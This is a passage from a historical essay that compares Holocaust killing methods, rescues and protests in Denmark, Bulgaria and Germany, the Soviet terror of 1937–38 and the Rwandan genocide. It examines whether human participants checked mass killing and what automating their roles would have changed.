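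But the death toll had already risen sharply before gas vans reached the front. Friedrich Jeckeln, an SS and police commander in Ukraine, organised the shooting of 23,600 people at Kamianets-Podilskyi in August 1941. A month later his forces and an Einsatzgruppe unit shot 33,771 at Babi Yar, a ravine outside Kyiv. Jeckeln killed on this scale by using more men and dividing the labour more finely. Russell counts some of these changes as ways of reducing strain, along with alcohol and the use of auxiliaries. This makes his thesis hard to test, because almost any change that sped up the killing also made it easier for somebody. Lying to the victims, for example, both prevented resistance and spared the guards distressing scenes.

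Russell suggests that the squads found German Jews especially hard to shoot because they resembled the shooters' families and neighbours. Wilhelm Kube, the German official in charge of Belarus, did object to shooting them. But Jäger's men shot nearly 3,000 German Jews in Kaunas in November 1941, and a few days later Jeckeln, on his own initiative, had 1,000 people from Berlin killed near Riga. Himmler's order to spare the Berlin transport arrived too late. Four days after that massacre, by Jeckeln's account, Himmler told him that shooting was too complicated and affected the men badly, and that gas vans would be better.

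The thesis therefore explains the SS's interest in gas better than it explains the rise in victims. Relief for the shooters was an important reason to look for another method. The surge in killing in 1942 also depended on Himmler's deadline, the railways and the police who emptied the ghettos. In Harvest Festival, when the SS wanted a quick massacre and no longer had the Reinhard camps, it still found more than 2,000 men who would shoot.

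### What mechanisation improved

The camps raised the daily death toll over a long period, but some mass shootings killed more people per day. Over Stone's 100 days, the three camps killed an average of about 10,800 people a day. The shooters at Babi Yar killed nearly 17,000 a day, and those at Harvest Festival about 21,000. Such massacres required gathering large forces in one place, which would have been very hard to repeat every day for three months. The camps did not have to do this, because trains brought the victims to a permanent staff.

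Deaths per participant rose sharply at the killing sites. It is much less certain that they rose for the operation as a whole, since the police still had to go from town to town. If the rough estimate of 75 deaths per participant is anywhere near right, Operation Reinhard needed about as much labour per death as many mass shootings did.

Mechanisation probably also increased the share of Europe's Jews that the killers reached, though railways and police contributed as much as the camps. The killers could hide the murder of Dutch or French Jews far more easily in a camp in Poland than beside a pit near Amsterdam or Paris. But killers who relied mainly on shooting could also reach almost everyone, as in Lithuania, where about nine in ten Jews died.

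The camps sharply reduced the number of people whose cooperation the organisers needed for the killing itself. They needed fewer than 500 Germans and guards in the three camps at any one time, and could fill the German posts with men who had already killed patients in Germany. Elsewhere they still needed thousands of policemen, officials and railwaymen. These people could have stopped the deportations by refusing together, but because the camps spared them from doing the killing themselves, they had lost one of their strongest reasons to refuse.

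## Refusal by officials and the public in Denmark, Bulgaria and Germany

In most of occupied Europe, the officials, policemen and railwaymen who made deportation possible never refused together. In Denmark and Bulgaria in 1943, enough people refused or protested at once that most of the Jews there survived. In Germany in August 1941, Hitler halted the gassing of disabled patients three weeks after a bishop denounced it from the pulpit. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that human participants made no difference. But Bulgaria also deported thousands of other Jews in 1943, and German hospitals went on killing patients until the end of the war.

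### Denmark, October 1943

Germany occupied Denmark in April 1940 but left its government, courts and police in place, because it wanted Danish farm produce and regarded the Danes as racial kin. The Danish government cooperated in much else but refused to pass any law against the country's roughly 8,000 Jews. According to Therkel Stræde's *Escape of the Danish Jews* (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the Germans never proposed registering the Jews or making them wear the yellow star, because they knew the Danes would refuse. This is a rare documented case of officials stopping a measure only because they were expected to refuse it.

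The arrangement collapsed in August 1943, when strikes and sabotage led the Germans to declare a state of emergency and the government stopped functioning. On 8 September Werner Best, the SS general who ran the occupation administration, told Berlin that the time had come to deal with the Jews. Hitler agreed a week later. On 28 September Best received final approval and told Georg Duckwitz, a shipping expert at the German legation and a long-standing Nazi party member. Duckwitz immediately warned leading Social Democrats, who passed the news to the Jewish community.

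The community's chairman did not believe the warning at first, because the government's protection had worked for three years. But the next morning Rabbi Marcus Melchior interrupted a service at the Copenhagen synagogue and told everyone there to spread the word. He also sent two of his children around the city by bicycle with lists of people to tell (DeLong, *The Flight of the Danish Jews in 1943*, 2016).

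The round-up began on the evening of 1 October. According to Bak (2016), in *Repatriation and restitution of Holocaust victims in post-war Denmark*, at least 1,500 German policemen were available, with detailed address lists and Danish SS volunteers as guides. By morning they had arrested 281 people. The lists were of little use because most people listed had left home. The police also had orders to keep the operation orderly, so they generally did not break down doors.

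Friends, strangers, doctors and students hid the refugees. Sweden had announced on the radio that it would accept them, and fishermen took most of them across the strait, which was five to ten kilometres wide in places. Some fishermen charged nothing, but one asked a family of three for 10,000 kroner, which they could not pay. Rescue groups soon brought the average fare down to about 500 kroner, or six weeks' wages for an unskilled worker, and arranged for richer refugees to pay for poorer ones.

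The Danish police had orders not to assist in the manhunt, and most officers sided with the refugees. When the Gestapo raided the fishing town of Gilleleje, the local police refused to take part. The Gestapo still caught 80 people there, probably with the help of a Danish informer who led them to the church where some were hiding.

In all, 7,742 people fled to Sweden, including non-Jewish spouses. The Germans deported 472 people, nearly all to Theresienstadt, where 53 of them died. Danish officials kept pressing for access to the deportees, and in November Best and Eichmann agreed that the deportees could stay in the ghetto and receive Danish visitors. The Germans later sent only one of them to Auschwitz, whereas they sent some 88,000 other prisoners from Theresienstadt to the killing centres.

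The Germans' half-hearted pursuit also helped the Jews escape. Bak points out that after the first night the Germans left it to a small office that depended on Danish informers, while the army remained largely passive. Some historians suspect that Best was content to drive the Jews out of Denmark and used Duckwitz to do it, which would make the leak closer to policy than to defiance. Best had proposed the deportation himself, and after the war both men had good reason to present themselves as rescuers. But even if Best wanted the Jews to escape, it was the refugees and their helpers who found the beds and boats, at a time when they expected severe punishment if caught.

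DeLong objects to calling these events a rescue because the word implies that the Jews were passive. They spread the warning themselves and abandoned their homes within three days, often with no time to collect their savings.

Officials who meant well did not always help. Nils Svenningsen, the senior civil servant in the Foreign Ministry, proposed that the Danish authorities themselves intern the Jews, hoping to keep them in the country. Danish policemen would have made the arrests. Fortunately, the Germans rejected his proposal.

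### One Bulgarian state, two outcomes

Bulgaria was Germany's ally and had its own anti-Jewish laws. In February 1943 its Commissariat for Jewish Affairs agreed with Eichmann's representative to deport 20,000 Jews as a first stage. Most of them lived in Macedonia, Thrace and the Pirot district, which Bulgaria had occupied in 1941. Bulgarian soldiers and police rounded up the Jews in these territories in early March. Vagabond's *Rescue of Bulgaria's Jews* counts 7,122 from Macedonia, 4,221 from Thrace and 185 from Pirot, and says the Bulgarian state railways carried them away in cattle cars. The usual total of 11,343 seems to leave out Pirot. Nearly all the deportees had died by the end of the month, most of them at Treblinka.

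To reach 20,000, the Commissariat also needed nearly 9,000 Jews from within Bulgaria's old borders. Police began to round them up on 9 March in Kyustendil, Plovdiv and other towns. That day a delegation from Kyustendil went to see its member of parliament, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker and a member of the governing majority. Peshev went from one leader to another. The interior minister told him that no deportation was planned, but then warned the prime minister that the plan had leaked, according to Yad Vashem's *The Courage to Defy*. The government postponed the deportation, and the trains waiting for these families never left.

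Peshev then gathered signatures for a letter of protest. The majority in parliament voted him down, and on 30 March he lost his post as deputy speaker. Officials went back to preparing the deportations. But opposition politicians, intellectuals and leaders of the Orthodox Church were now protesting too, and in May Tsar Boris III cancelled the plan, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Bulgaria*. He expelled almost 20,000 Jews from Sofia to the provinces instead. The state took most of their property and put the men to forced labour, but about 50,000 Bulgarian Jews were still alive in 1945.

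The government replaced Peshev within weeks, but his protest worked because it exposed the plan while there was time to stop it, and because other people carried on after his removal. Boris may also have been thinking about his position after the war, since Germany had just lost the battle of Stalingrad. It is hard to know how much each of these pressures contributed.

None of this helped the Jews of the occupied territories. Their last transport left on 29 March, while politicians in Sofia were still arguing about the Jews of Bulgaria itself. Bulgaria had not granted the Jews of the occupied territories citizenship, and they had no politician like Peshev to represent them. The contrast is unusually informative because the same government, police and railways were involved in both cases. There is little sign that the policemen in Kyustendil were more reluctant than those in Skopje, but the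 men who gave the orders stood to lose more politically by deporting Bulgarian citizens.

### Germany and the halt to T4

In T4, named after its Berlin address at Tiergartenstrasse 4, the German government murdered adults from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (Hohendorf, 2016) describes the procedure. Institutions filled in a one-page form for each patient. The Berlin office sent copies to three of its 42 medical assessors, who marked a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival without seeing the patient. The main criterion was whether the patient could do useful work. After a senior doctor confirmed a decision to kill, buses took the victims to one of six centres, where doctors killed them with carbon monoxide. Families received a false death certificate, usually dated about two weeks after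 the death, and T4 collected payments for the patient's care in the meantime.

By its own count, T4 had killed 70,273 people by August 1941. It could not keep the killings secret. Some death certificates gave appendicitis as the cause for people who had had their appendix removed years before, and in July 1940 a judge told the minister of justice that everybody knew about the murders.

On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killing. He asked his congregation whether people had "the right to live only as long as we are productive". If so, he warned, the state could also kill the old, people injured at work and badly wounded soldiers. He had the sermon printed, according to Facing History & Ourselves' *Protesting Medical Killing*. On 24 August Hitler ordered the gassings to stop.

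Nazi leaders agreed that Galen had committed treason, and the regional party chief wanted him executed. Hitler forbade any punishment because he feared it would damage Catholics' enthusiasm for the war, according to Stoltzfus and Maier-Katkin's *Nazi Responses to Popular Protest in the Reich*. Less prominent clergymen had no such protection. The Gestapo held Paul Braune, a Protestant pastor who had objected through official channels, for about ten weeks. Ernst Wilm, a village pastor who spoke out in church, spent three years in Dachau, according to Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors*.

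The halt applied only to the gassing of adult patients. The separate programme for killing disabled children continued, and three of the six centres went on gassing concentration camp prisoners. From August 1942 doctors and nurses in many hospitals killed adult patients by drug overdose or starvation. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, estimates that about 200,000 patients died in Germany and Austria during the whole "euthanasia" programme. Nearly two-thirds of them died outside T4's gas chambers, though some died before the halt.

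This sequence is awkward for the efficiency argument, because the regime stopped the more mechanised form of killing and continued with the one that needed more people. Six centres with buses and crematoria were more conspicuous than a nurse giving an overdose on an ordinary ward. Many more medical staff had to take part, but the regime found enough who would. So a method that needs more people is not necessarily easier to stop, especially if each participant can work out of public sight.

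### Did protest cause the halt?

The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* attributes Hitler's order to halt T4 to protest and widespread public knowledge of the killing. A rival explanation is that T4 had reached its target. Its planners had reckoned that of every 1,000 Germans, ten needed psychiatric treatment, five of those were in institutions and one of the five should die, which gave a target of about 70,000 for the whole population. An article in The Conversation (2023) reports that T4 stopped when it reached this quota and that most of its staff then went on to help murder the Jews.

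T4 went on collecting registration forms after the halt, and hospitals went on killing, which suggests that the regime did not consider the killing finished, even though the death toll closely matched the target. Hohendorf calls the halt a tactical decision to protect public morale. T4 had killed half or more of the institutional patients in the regions it reached first, and killing the same share everywhere would have meant many more deaths.

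The timing of the protests is less clear than in the popular story. Lifton observes that many came after 24 August, from people who plainly thought the programme was still running. These later protests cannot have caused the order, though they may have discouraged Hitler from reversing it. The historian Götz Aly, quoted on the blog Finding Ruth, thinks Hitler had several reasons. This seems right, since stopping was easier once the programme had reached its target, while the protests best explain why the killing afterwards was so much quieter.

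Hitler feared public discontent because he believed that a collapse of morale at home had cost Germany the First World War. Winfried Süß, a specialist on Galen, argues that protest had more influence when the regime was failing to deliver the successes it had promised. In early 1943 non-Jewish women gathered in Berlin's Rosenstrasse to demand the release of their Jewish husbands and relatives. The Gestapo repeatedly threatened the women but never carried out its threats, and it released most of the prisoners. Historians dispute whether the regime had meant to deport these men. Stoltzfus has long argued that it had, and he thinks the women saved them.

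Such tolerance had narrow limits. *The Time When Hitler Blinked*, The Forward's review of another book by Stoltzfus, notes that the regime executed White Rose students for distributing leaflets against the war and the murder of Jews. Galen spoke for millions of Germans whose own relatives might be killed next, but no German bishop made a comparable public protest when the deportation of German Jews began that autumn.

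### Why survival differed between countries

In *Accounting for Genocide* (1979), the sociologist Helen Fein made the first systematic attempt to explain why the share of Jews killed varied so much, comparing 22 states and regions occupied by or allied with Germany. The success of antisemitic movements before the war and the extent of SS control during it explained most of the variation. More Jews died where either was greater. Fein also studied the churches, the Jewish councils that the Germans set up, and the movements that defended Jews in Denmark, Belgium and Bulgaria. Where the head of the main church publicly condemned the deportations before or as soon as they began, most Jews avoided deportation.

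Fein's two variables fit the cases reasonably well. Antisemitic parties had been weak in both Denmark and the Netherlands, but the SS was much stronger in the Netherlands, where nearly three-quarters of the Jews died. SS control must therefore explain most of the difference in death rates, along with geography and the Dutch population register.

The church result is harder to interpret. Bishops were more likely to speak out where antisemitism was weak and the SS could not easily punish them, so their protests may partly reflect conditions that would have helped Jews anyway. These effects are difficult to separate with only 22 cases. In the review *Quantitative Measurement of Features of the Holocaust*, Weiss found the model interesting but concluded that nobody had yet worked out how to put such history into numbers. National antisemitism alone also cannot explain why the same Bulgarian government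 deported nearly all the Jews from one territory and none from another.

*Hegemony and the Holocaust* (Hollander, 2017) compares eight countries and finds that senior officials who stayed in office and collaborated could often trade military and economic help for a slow or incomplete deportation of Jews. Some officials objected to deportation on moral grounds, but others knew that deporting local Jews would be unpopular. This pattern fits Denmark up to August 1943 and Bulgaria throughout. It also explains why such bargains so often failed to protect foreigners and people in annexed territory, whose removal did the officials little political harm at home. It does not explain the Danish escape, which took place after the bargain had broken down.

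By then survival depended on people who could hide others without being betrayed. In *Protectors of Pluralism*, Robert Braun (2019) found that local religious minorities in the Low Countries, such as Catholics in a mostly Protestant district, were more likely to shelter Jews. They tended to sympathise with another minority, and their close-knit congregations made secrets easier to keep.

### What machines would have replaced

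Refusal worked best when people had time to act on a warning, when organised groups could help them, and when the Germans had few men on the spot and could not quickly replace officials who refused. Machines would have affected each of these conditions differently.

The Danish warning came from senior officials, with Best telling Duckwitz. Neither man's work would have been given to a machine, so automating the arrests would not have prevented this leak. It would have prevented leaks by lower-ranking people, such as the warnings from policemen in Paris in 1942. People in Kyustendil raised the alarm because of the deportations from Thrace and Macedonia and the preparations within Bulgaria's old borders. Peshev had just enough time to intervene, but a faster operation might have been over before he reached a minister.

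Machines would have helped the Germans most with their shortage of men. They had only a few patrol boats in the strait and 1,500 policemen, many of whom did not know the country. The Danish police knew it but refused to help, and the Germans could not have replaced a national police force in a month. Joint refusal like this matters even when individuals are easy to replace. A system that could watch the coast and search for people without local help would have made the Danish policemen's refusal almost irrelevant.

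The doctors, students and fishermen who hid and ferried the refugees had no part in the deportation, so they would still have been there to help if machines had carried it out, although better surveillance could have caught more of them.

Galen and Peshev had a different kind of power, because Hitler needed Catholics to keep fighting and Boris needed support from parliament and the Church. Neither man could stop a bus or a train, and there is no sign that T4's drivers and doctors walked out after Galen's sermon. A government could hand every task in a killing operation to machines and still depend on soldiers, workers and taxpayers who have no part in it. Counting only the people needed to carry out the killing therefore misses part of the human check on it. Protests like Galen's and Peshev's would lose their force only if machines could also fight the war and run the economy.

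The Jews of Skopje had no such people to defend them. The Bulgarian policemen, soldiers and railwaymen who deported them carried out the plan, so replacing these men with machines would not have deprived the victims of any protection.

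## The Soviet terror of 1937 and 1938 and Rwanda in 1994

The Soviet secret police shot about 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, usually in the back of the head. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and villagers killed at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes and clubs. Neither government built a death camp like Treblinka. The two cases therefore test whether killing on this scale requires machinery, or officials who stay at a distance from their victims.

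### A production plan for executions

By 1937 Joseph Stalin expected war, and he feared that hostile groups inside the Soviet Union would help an invader. The largest of these groups was the "kulaks", better-off peasants whom his government had dispossessed and deported a few years earlier. In early July he told regional leaders to register kulaks and criminals who had returned home from exile or prison. The leaders had five days to report how many they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. The NKVD, which ran the secret police and the labour camps, turned their replies into a plan. Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, signed it on 30 July as Order No. 00447.

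The order set each region two quotas, one for executions and the other for terms of eight to ten years in camps or prisons. *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002) puts the first quotas at 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms, to be completed in four months. Of the executions, 10,000 were for people already in labour camps (The Dmitriev Affair, *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*). Paul Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, likens the order to a Soviet economic plan and calculates that it required 883 executions every working day.

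Ezhov changed some of the figures the regions sent him. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, had registered 8,500 people for execution in his region. The order gave him a quota of 5,000, according to the extract published as *Mass Repressions*.

In each district a group of NKVD officers drew up arrest lists, using card files on passports, criminal records and people expelled from the party. They arrested and interrogated the suspects, then sent the files to a troika, a board of three that usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. The troika never saw the accused. A confession was enough to convict, and interrogators routinely used torture to get one. They also had to uncover each prisoner's accomplices, which gave them more people to arrest.

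By 1938 a file might contain only a name, an address, an occupation and a one-line charge. An officer from Tyumen in Siberia recalled presenting 50 or 60 cases an hour to the troika. In Omsk, the troika passed 937 death sentences in one day, according to NeMoskva (2025). If it sat for ten hours, it spent an average of less than forty seconds on each.

The members of the troika were desk perpetrators in the purest sense, but the officers below them who arrested and tortured the prisoners also shot them, often after drinking heavily. One of these officers described himself as "the interrogator, the judge, and the executioner". Sergei Mironov, the NKVD chief in Western Siberia, told his officers to choose burial places in advance and to cut the turf so that they could lay it back over the graves. The order was written without euphemisms and directed that people in the first category be shot.

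The operation lasted more than fifteen months instead of the planned four. The troikas sentenced 767,397 people, 386,798 of them to death, five times the original quota for executions. They averaged about 830 death sentences a day, compared with about 620 in the plan. At the same time, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans and others with supposed foreign ties. These and the ordinary political trials brought the total to about 700,000 executions, or roughly 1,500 a day. The historian Nicolas Werth, quoted in The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, puts the total at 800,000, which would be more than 1,600 a day.

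### Officials who asked for higher quotas

Regional chiefs could not exceed their quotas without permission, but they could apply for an increase. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) also allows them to reduce the figures and to move people from the execution list to the camp list, so on paper an official could choose to shoot fewer people. The overwhelming majority of known requests were for higher quotas.

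Omsk began with a quota of 1,000 executions. On 1 August, four days before the operation officially started, the chairman of its troika reported more than 3,000 arrests and asked for a higher limit. He boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, after a coal miner whom Soviet propaganda celebrated for exceeding his work norm. Stalin later raised the quota to 8,000. By 10 December the troika had condemned 11,050 people to death, and the region's NKVD chief wrote to Ezhov asking him to approve the last fifty death sentences, which exceeded the latest limit.

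Officials in the Gorky region had sentenced 9,600 people by February 1938, when they sent Stalin a telegram asking for another 3,000 executions and 2,000 prison terms. The telegram appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016). In Western Siberia, an NKVD officer remembered that the mood "reached ecstasy" when he and his colleagues learned that their region ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies.

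The NKVD chiefs who asked for higher targets did not behave like cogs, if a cog only does what the mechanism makes it do. But their requests do not necessarily show zeal. Gregory points out that Soviet factory managers rarely asked for higher targets, while NKVD chiefs did so because failing to ask might look like reluctance or even treason. Ezhov encouraged them, telling a new chief in Smolensk that he could have any quota he needed and that it was "better too far than not far enough".

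Jansen and Petrov conclude that local initiative followed the leadership's wishes and that most regions stayed strictly within their quotas as raised by Moscow. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) gives the regions somewhat more weight, finding that they influenced the choice of victims, the size of the quotas and the length of the operation, but that their role remained subordinate.

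A frightened chief and a fanatical one would have sent the same telegram, so the telegrams do not reveal what these men felt. They do show that the operation depended on officials who guessed what their superiors wanted and competed to supply it, much as Eichmann's staff did. A machine that carried out the order of 30 July exactly as written would have stopped at 75,950 executions. The other roughly 310,000 death sentences followed from requests that people made and others approved. Stalin could have raised the figures without being asked, but he would have had to decide how many more victims to demand and where to find them.

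### Officials who held back

In mid-July Ezhov called the regional chiefs to Moscow for a briefing. Mironov later testified that Ezhov had threatened those who were slow to make arrests, and that the NKVD arrested four to six chiefs before the rest went home. Another officer heard that the Omsk chief, Salyn, had protested against the quotas and that Ezhov had him arrested on the spot.

The dates do not quite fit these stories. Salyn lost his post on 23 July but was not arrested until 10 August. Two other chiefs whom Ezhov had supposedly criticised were promoted that autumn. The Orenburg chief, Uspenskii, remembered no opposition at the meeting and said that those present "tried to surpass each other" with their figures. Both he and Mironov were prisoners of the NKVD when they testified, and Mironov had an obvious reason to claim that Ezhov had forced him.

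Even so, the danger was real. Several regional chiefs were arrested that July, whatever the reasons, whereas Kitterman found no proof that any German died for refusing to kill civilians or prisoners. Obedience did not guarantee safety either. Mironov was under arrest by January 1939, and Ezhov, whom Stalin made a scapegoat for the terror's excesses, was executed in 1940. Most of their subordinates escaped punishment.

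If Salyn did protest, it made very little difference. Nine days after he lost his post, officials in Omsk were asking for a higher quota. The request probably came from his successor, Gorbach, since the NKVD chief normally chaired the troika. A regional police chief was therefore about as easy to replace as a rifleman at Józefów.

In 1935 local party leaders passively obstructed a campaign to check party members. Jansen and Petrov think that one purpose of the terror was to replace such people with younger officials who would carry out any order. Stalin and a few colleagues personally approved death sentences for 38,679 members of the elite. He weakened a human check on his power by killing the people who might have exercised it. A ruler with suitable machines would have had less need to kill them.

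Paperwork slowed the killing more than conscience did. In the national operations, regional officials had to send bound lists of cases to Moscow, where department heads might get through 600 to 2,000 cases in an evening. Even at that speed a backlog built up, and some regions waited months for an answer. In September 1938 the leadership handed the decisions to new regional troikas, which by 1 November had sentenced 93,137 people, 63,921 of them to death.

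A computer could have cleared the backlog earlier, but the delay was easy to remove without one because the officials in Moscow had hardly been examining the cases. Stalin ended the mass operations in November 1938, and there is little sign that he did so because he had run out of willing executioners. Machines might have made this terror faster, but Stalin had already broken his officials' independence, so replacing them with machines would have removed little restraint on the killing.

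### From the ministries to the hills in Rwanda

Rwanda is a small, densely populated country in central Africa. Most of its people were Hutu, and the 1991 census counted 8.4 per cent as Tutsi. The two groups spoke the same language and often intermarried, but colonial rule had hardened the division between them. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of mainly Tutsi exiles, invaded the country. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, died on 6 April 1994 when unknown attackers shot down his plane. Hutu extremists in the army and the political parties then formed an interim government and set out to kill the Tutsi, as well as Hutu who opposed them. The killing lasted until the RPF won the war in July.

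*The Organization* is a chapter of *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), the historian Alison Des Forges's report on the genocide for Human Rights Watch. It explains that the army and the militias had guns and training, but too few men to kill so many people so quickly. Before April, the militias had about 2,000 trained members in Kigali, the capital, and they grew to between 20,000 and 30,000 across the country. The organisers also wanted tens of thousands of civilians to take part in the killing, and many more to search, stand guard, burn houses and loot.

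They recruited these people through the administration that had run vaccination and literacy campaigns. The government sent orders to the prefects of the eleven prefectures, who passed them to the burgomasters, or mayors, of 145 communes. The burgomasters passed them to about 1,500 local councillors, who passed them to the heads of some 6,300 cells, the smallest administrative units. On 19 April the burgomaster of Bwakira told his subordinates to use whistles and drums to summon everyone to meetings "so that no one will be absent". Officials took careful minutes of such meetings and sent reports to their superiors.

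People were often ordered to find the "enemy" without being told what to do with him, but they understood what was meant. Burgomasters brought men to the massacre sites just as they had brought them to compulsory communal work, and soldiers usually took charge at the sites.

Yet not everyone in this hierarchy waited for instructions. Commitment to the killing mattered more than rank, so an eager deputy could push aside his prefect and a lieutenant could ignore a colonel. In the commune of Ntyazo, a medical assistant wrote to a member of parliament to ask for policemen, because the Tutsi his group was attacking were stronger than expected. In Kigali, when young men hesitated to strike, soldiers stoned the victims until the young men were ready to join in.

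According to a Rwandan government study, whose accuracy nobody can verify, 37.9 per cent of the victims died by machete, 16.8 per cent by club and 14.8 per cent by firearm. Guns were more important than the last figure suggests, because soldiers and militiamen used rifles and grenades to begin the attacks on churches and schools where thousands of Tutsi had taken refuge, and crowds with simpler weapons then joined in. Elsewhere, people armed with machetes could kill their neighbours because they knew which of them were Tutsi and where they lived, while other villagers guarded the roads and searched the fields and marshes.

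Rwanda thus had an efficient administration but very little of the distance that Bauman thought such killing required. The people who took the minutes may have been some distance from the massacre, but many of the killers lived within a short walk of the people they attacked.

### How many people killed

Estimates of the number of perpetrators in Rwanda once ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, the political scientist Scott Straus (2004) tried to find a better figure by drawing on interviews he held in 2002 with 210 prisoners in fifteen prisons. He chose most of them at random from prisoners who had pleaded guilty and already been sentenced, since they had less reason to lie than those awaiting trial.

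Straus counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined a group that killed or seriously injured civilians, even if that person struck nobody. Only one prisoner said he had attacked alone. The prisoners' accounts implied that an average attack involved 22 people from any one cell. Because the groups' membership changed from day to day, Straus estimated that 30 to 35 people per cell took part at some point. He multiplied this by the 5,852 cells where he believed genocide had occurred, added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and adjusted the result down for areas with few Tutsi. His estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of Hutu men aged 18 to 54.

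The weakest step is the increase from 22 to between 30 and 35, which Straus calls his best estimate based on his research in the country. Later evidence suggests that his total may be low. Until 2012, local courts called gacaca, with judges chosen from the community, heard nearly two million genocide cases. About two-thirds concerned property, and looting alone did not make someone a perpetrator by Straus's definition, but more than 600,000 other cases remain. One person could face several cases, and some accusations were false, so the number of cases cannot simply replace his estimate.

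The perpetrators did not share the killing equally. The prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. Straus applies this rate to a hypothetical total of 500,000 victims and 200,000 perpetrators, 180,000 of them ordinary civilians. The civilians would have killed 126,000 people, a quarter of the total. The other 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians, would have killed nearly 19 people each. This is only an illustration, because his sample probably left out many of the worst killers and prisoners may have understated what they did.

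The other 180,000 may still have been necessary. The economist Thorsten Rogall argues that such a high toll was possible only because so many civilians took part. Someone who killed no one might still have helped surround a house or found a family hiding in a field, making it easier for a man with a gun to kill.

Straus also asked about motives, although he warned that prisoners were especially likely to distort these answers. His later book, *The Order of Genocide*, emphasises fear and anger caused by the war, and pressure from other Hutu, more than long-standing hatred of Tutsi neighbours. Des Forges's evidence is consistent with this. A politician told radio listeners that the Tutsi planned to exterminate them, soldiers threatened Hutu who would not take part, and a government minister reminded villagers that they could eat Tutsi cattle. This partly supports the cog account, since many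 participants apparently did not need to hate the people they killed, but those who believed that their neighbours were about to murder them were hardly indifferent to them.

### Rwanda's daily rate and the Holocaust's

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in Rwanda. Straus uses Des Forges's figure of at least 500,000. Stone assumes 800,000 in his comparison with the Holocaust, and a Rwandan government census in 2000 counted 1,074,017. The table divides each figure by 100 days and by Straus's range for the number of perpetrators.

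| Estimated deaths | Deaths per day | Deaths per perpetrator |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 2.4 to 2.9 |
| 800,000 | 8,000 | 3.8 to 4.6 |
| 1,074,017 | 10,700 | 5.1 to 6.1 |

Even the highest daily rate is well below Stone's figure of 14,700 a day for 100 days in 1942. Before his study, many social scientists had described Rwanda as the most intense genocide of the twentieth century, with a rate three to five times that of the Holocaust. They were comparing it with the Holocaust's average over several years. Browning told Live Science that Rwanda had the higher average rate but the Holocaust had the higher peak.

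Stone, however, compared the worst 100 days of the Holocaust with the whole of the Rwandan genocide, which had its own peak. Des Forges thought that perhaps half of Rwanda's Tutsi had died by the time the largest massacres ended, around the end of April. If half of all the victims died in those first 24 days, the rate was about 10,400 a day for a toll of 500,000, and 16,700 for a toll of 800,000. The second figure is slightly higher than Stone's average for his 100 days. Which genocide was faster at its height remains uncertain because nobody has established Rwanda's death toll. Stone wrote in The Conversation that such comparisons are of limited use.

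The difference in labour is much clearer. Rwanda's killers came close to the pace of the death camps, and perhaps matched it for a few weeks, with a few deaths for each participant, compared with a roughly estimated 75 in Operation Reinhard. The two figures rest on different definitions, and Des Forges warned in another chapter for Human Rights Watch that no simple formula links the number of killers to the number of victims. But these problems can't fully explain so large a gap. A government can kill very quickly without machinery if it can persuade or force enough people to help.

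### How the government broke resistance in Butare and Gitarama

For nearly two weeks, the prefects of Butare and Gitarama and most of the burgomasters under them refused to help with the killing. They faced down crowds and arrested attackers, so relatively few Tutsi died there in that time. In Gitarama, Hutu and Tutsi fought side by side against militiamen who raided from neighbouring areas. Human Rights Watch's *Extending the Genocide* describes how the government overcame these officials by removing or killing some of them, threatening others and refusing them police protection.

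On 17 April the interim government dismissed Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare. Soldiers or policemen later executed him and killed his family. The interim president came to Butare to urge people to kill. Massacres killed more than half of the prefecture's Tutsi within two weeks, according to Human Rights Watch.

The prefect of Gitarama, Fidèle Uwizeye, kept his post longer, but the interim government had moved into his prefecture on 12 April, bringing soldiers and hundreds of militiamen. On 18 April he and his burgomasters asked the prime minister for help in stopping the violence. Party leaders at the meeting accused them of failing to support the militia, and a minister warned of serious consequences for officials who sided with the enemy. Jean-Paul Akayesu, the burgomaster of Taba, had protected Tutsi until then. Many witnesses at his trial said he began to support the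 killing straight afterwards.

Callixte Ndagijimana, the burgomaster of Mugina, continued to resist. The authorities withdrew his six policemen, and on 20 April militiamen from Kigali murdered him. The next day a local judge arrived at the market with soldiers, who told the crowd to kill. Over the following days, local people who had refused joined refugees from Burundi in massacring an estimated 5,000 to 7,000 Tutsi.

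When senior officers urged political leaders to stop the slaughter, the politicians reportedly answered that they had another way to continue if soldiers would not help. They probably meant the "self-defence" force of civilians that they were already organising under retired officers. In May and June the government dismissed several dozen more prefects, sub-prefects and burgomasters. It also began to pay the heads of cells, who had previously been unpaid.

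These officials had power while they held out. The government needed local people to do much of the killing, and a burgomaster who arrested the first attackers could discourage others from joining. The burgomaster of Nyamabuye later testified that he could have prevented killings in his commune if the government had not brought in soldiers and militiamen from outside. But each official depended on a few policemen, and the government could defeat the officials one area at a time. Their resistance was closer to a series of individual refusals than to the joint refusal of the Danish police.

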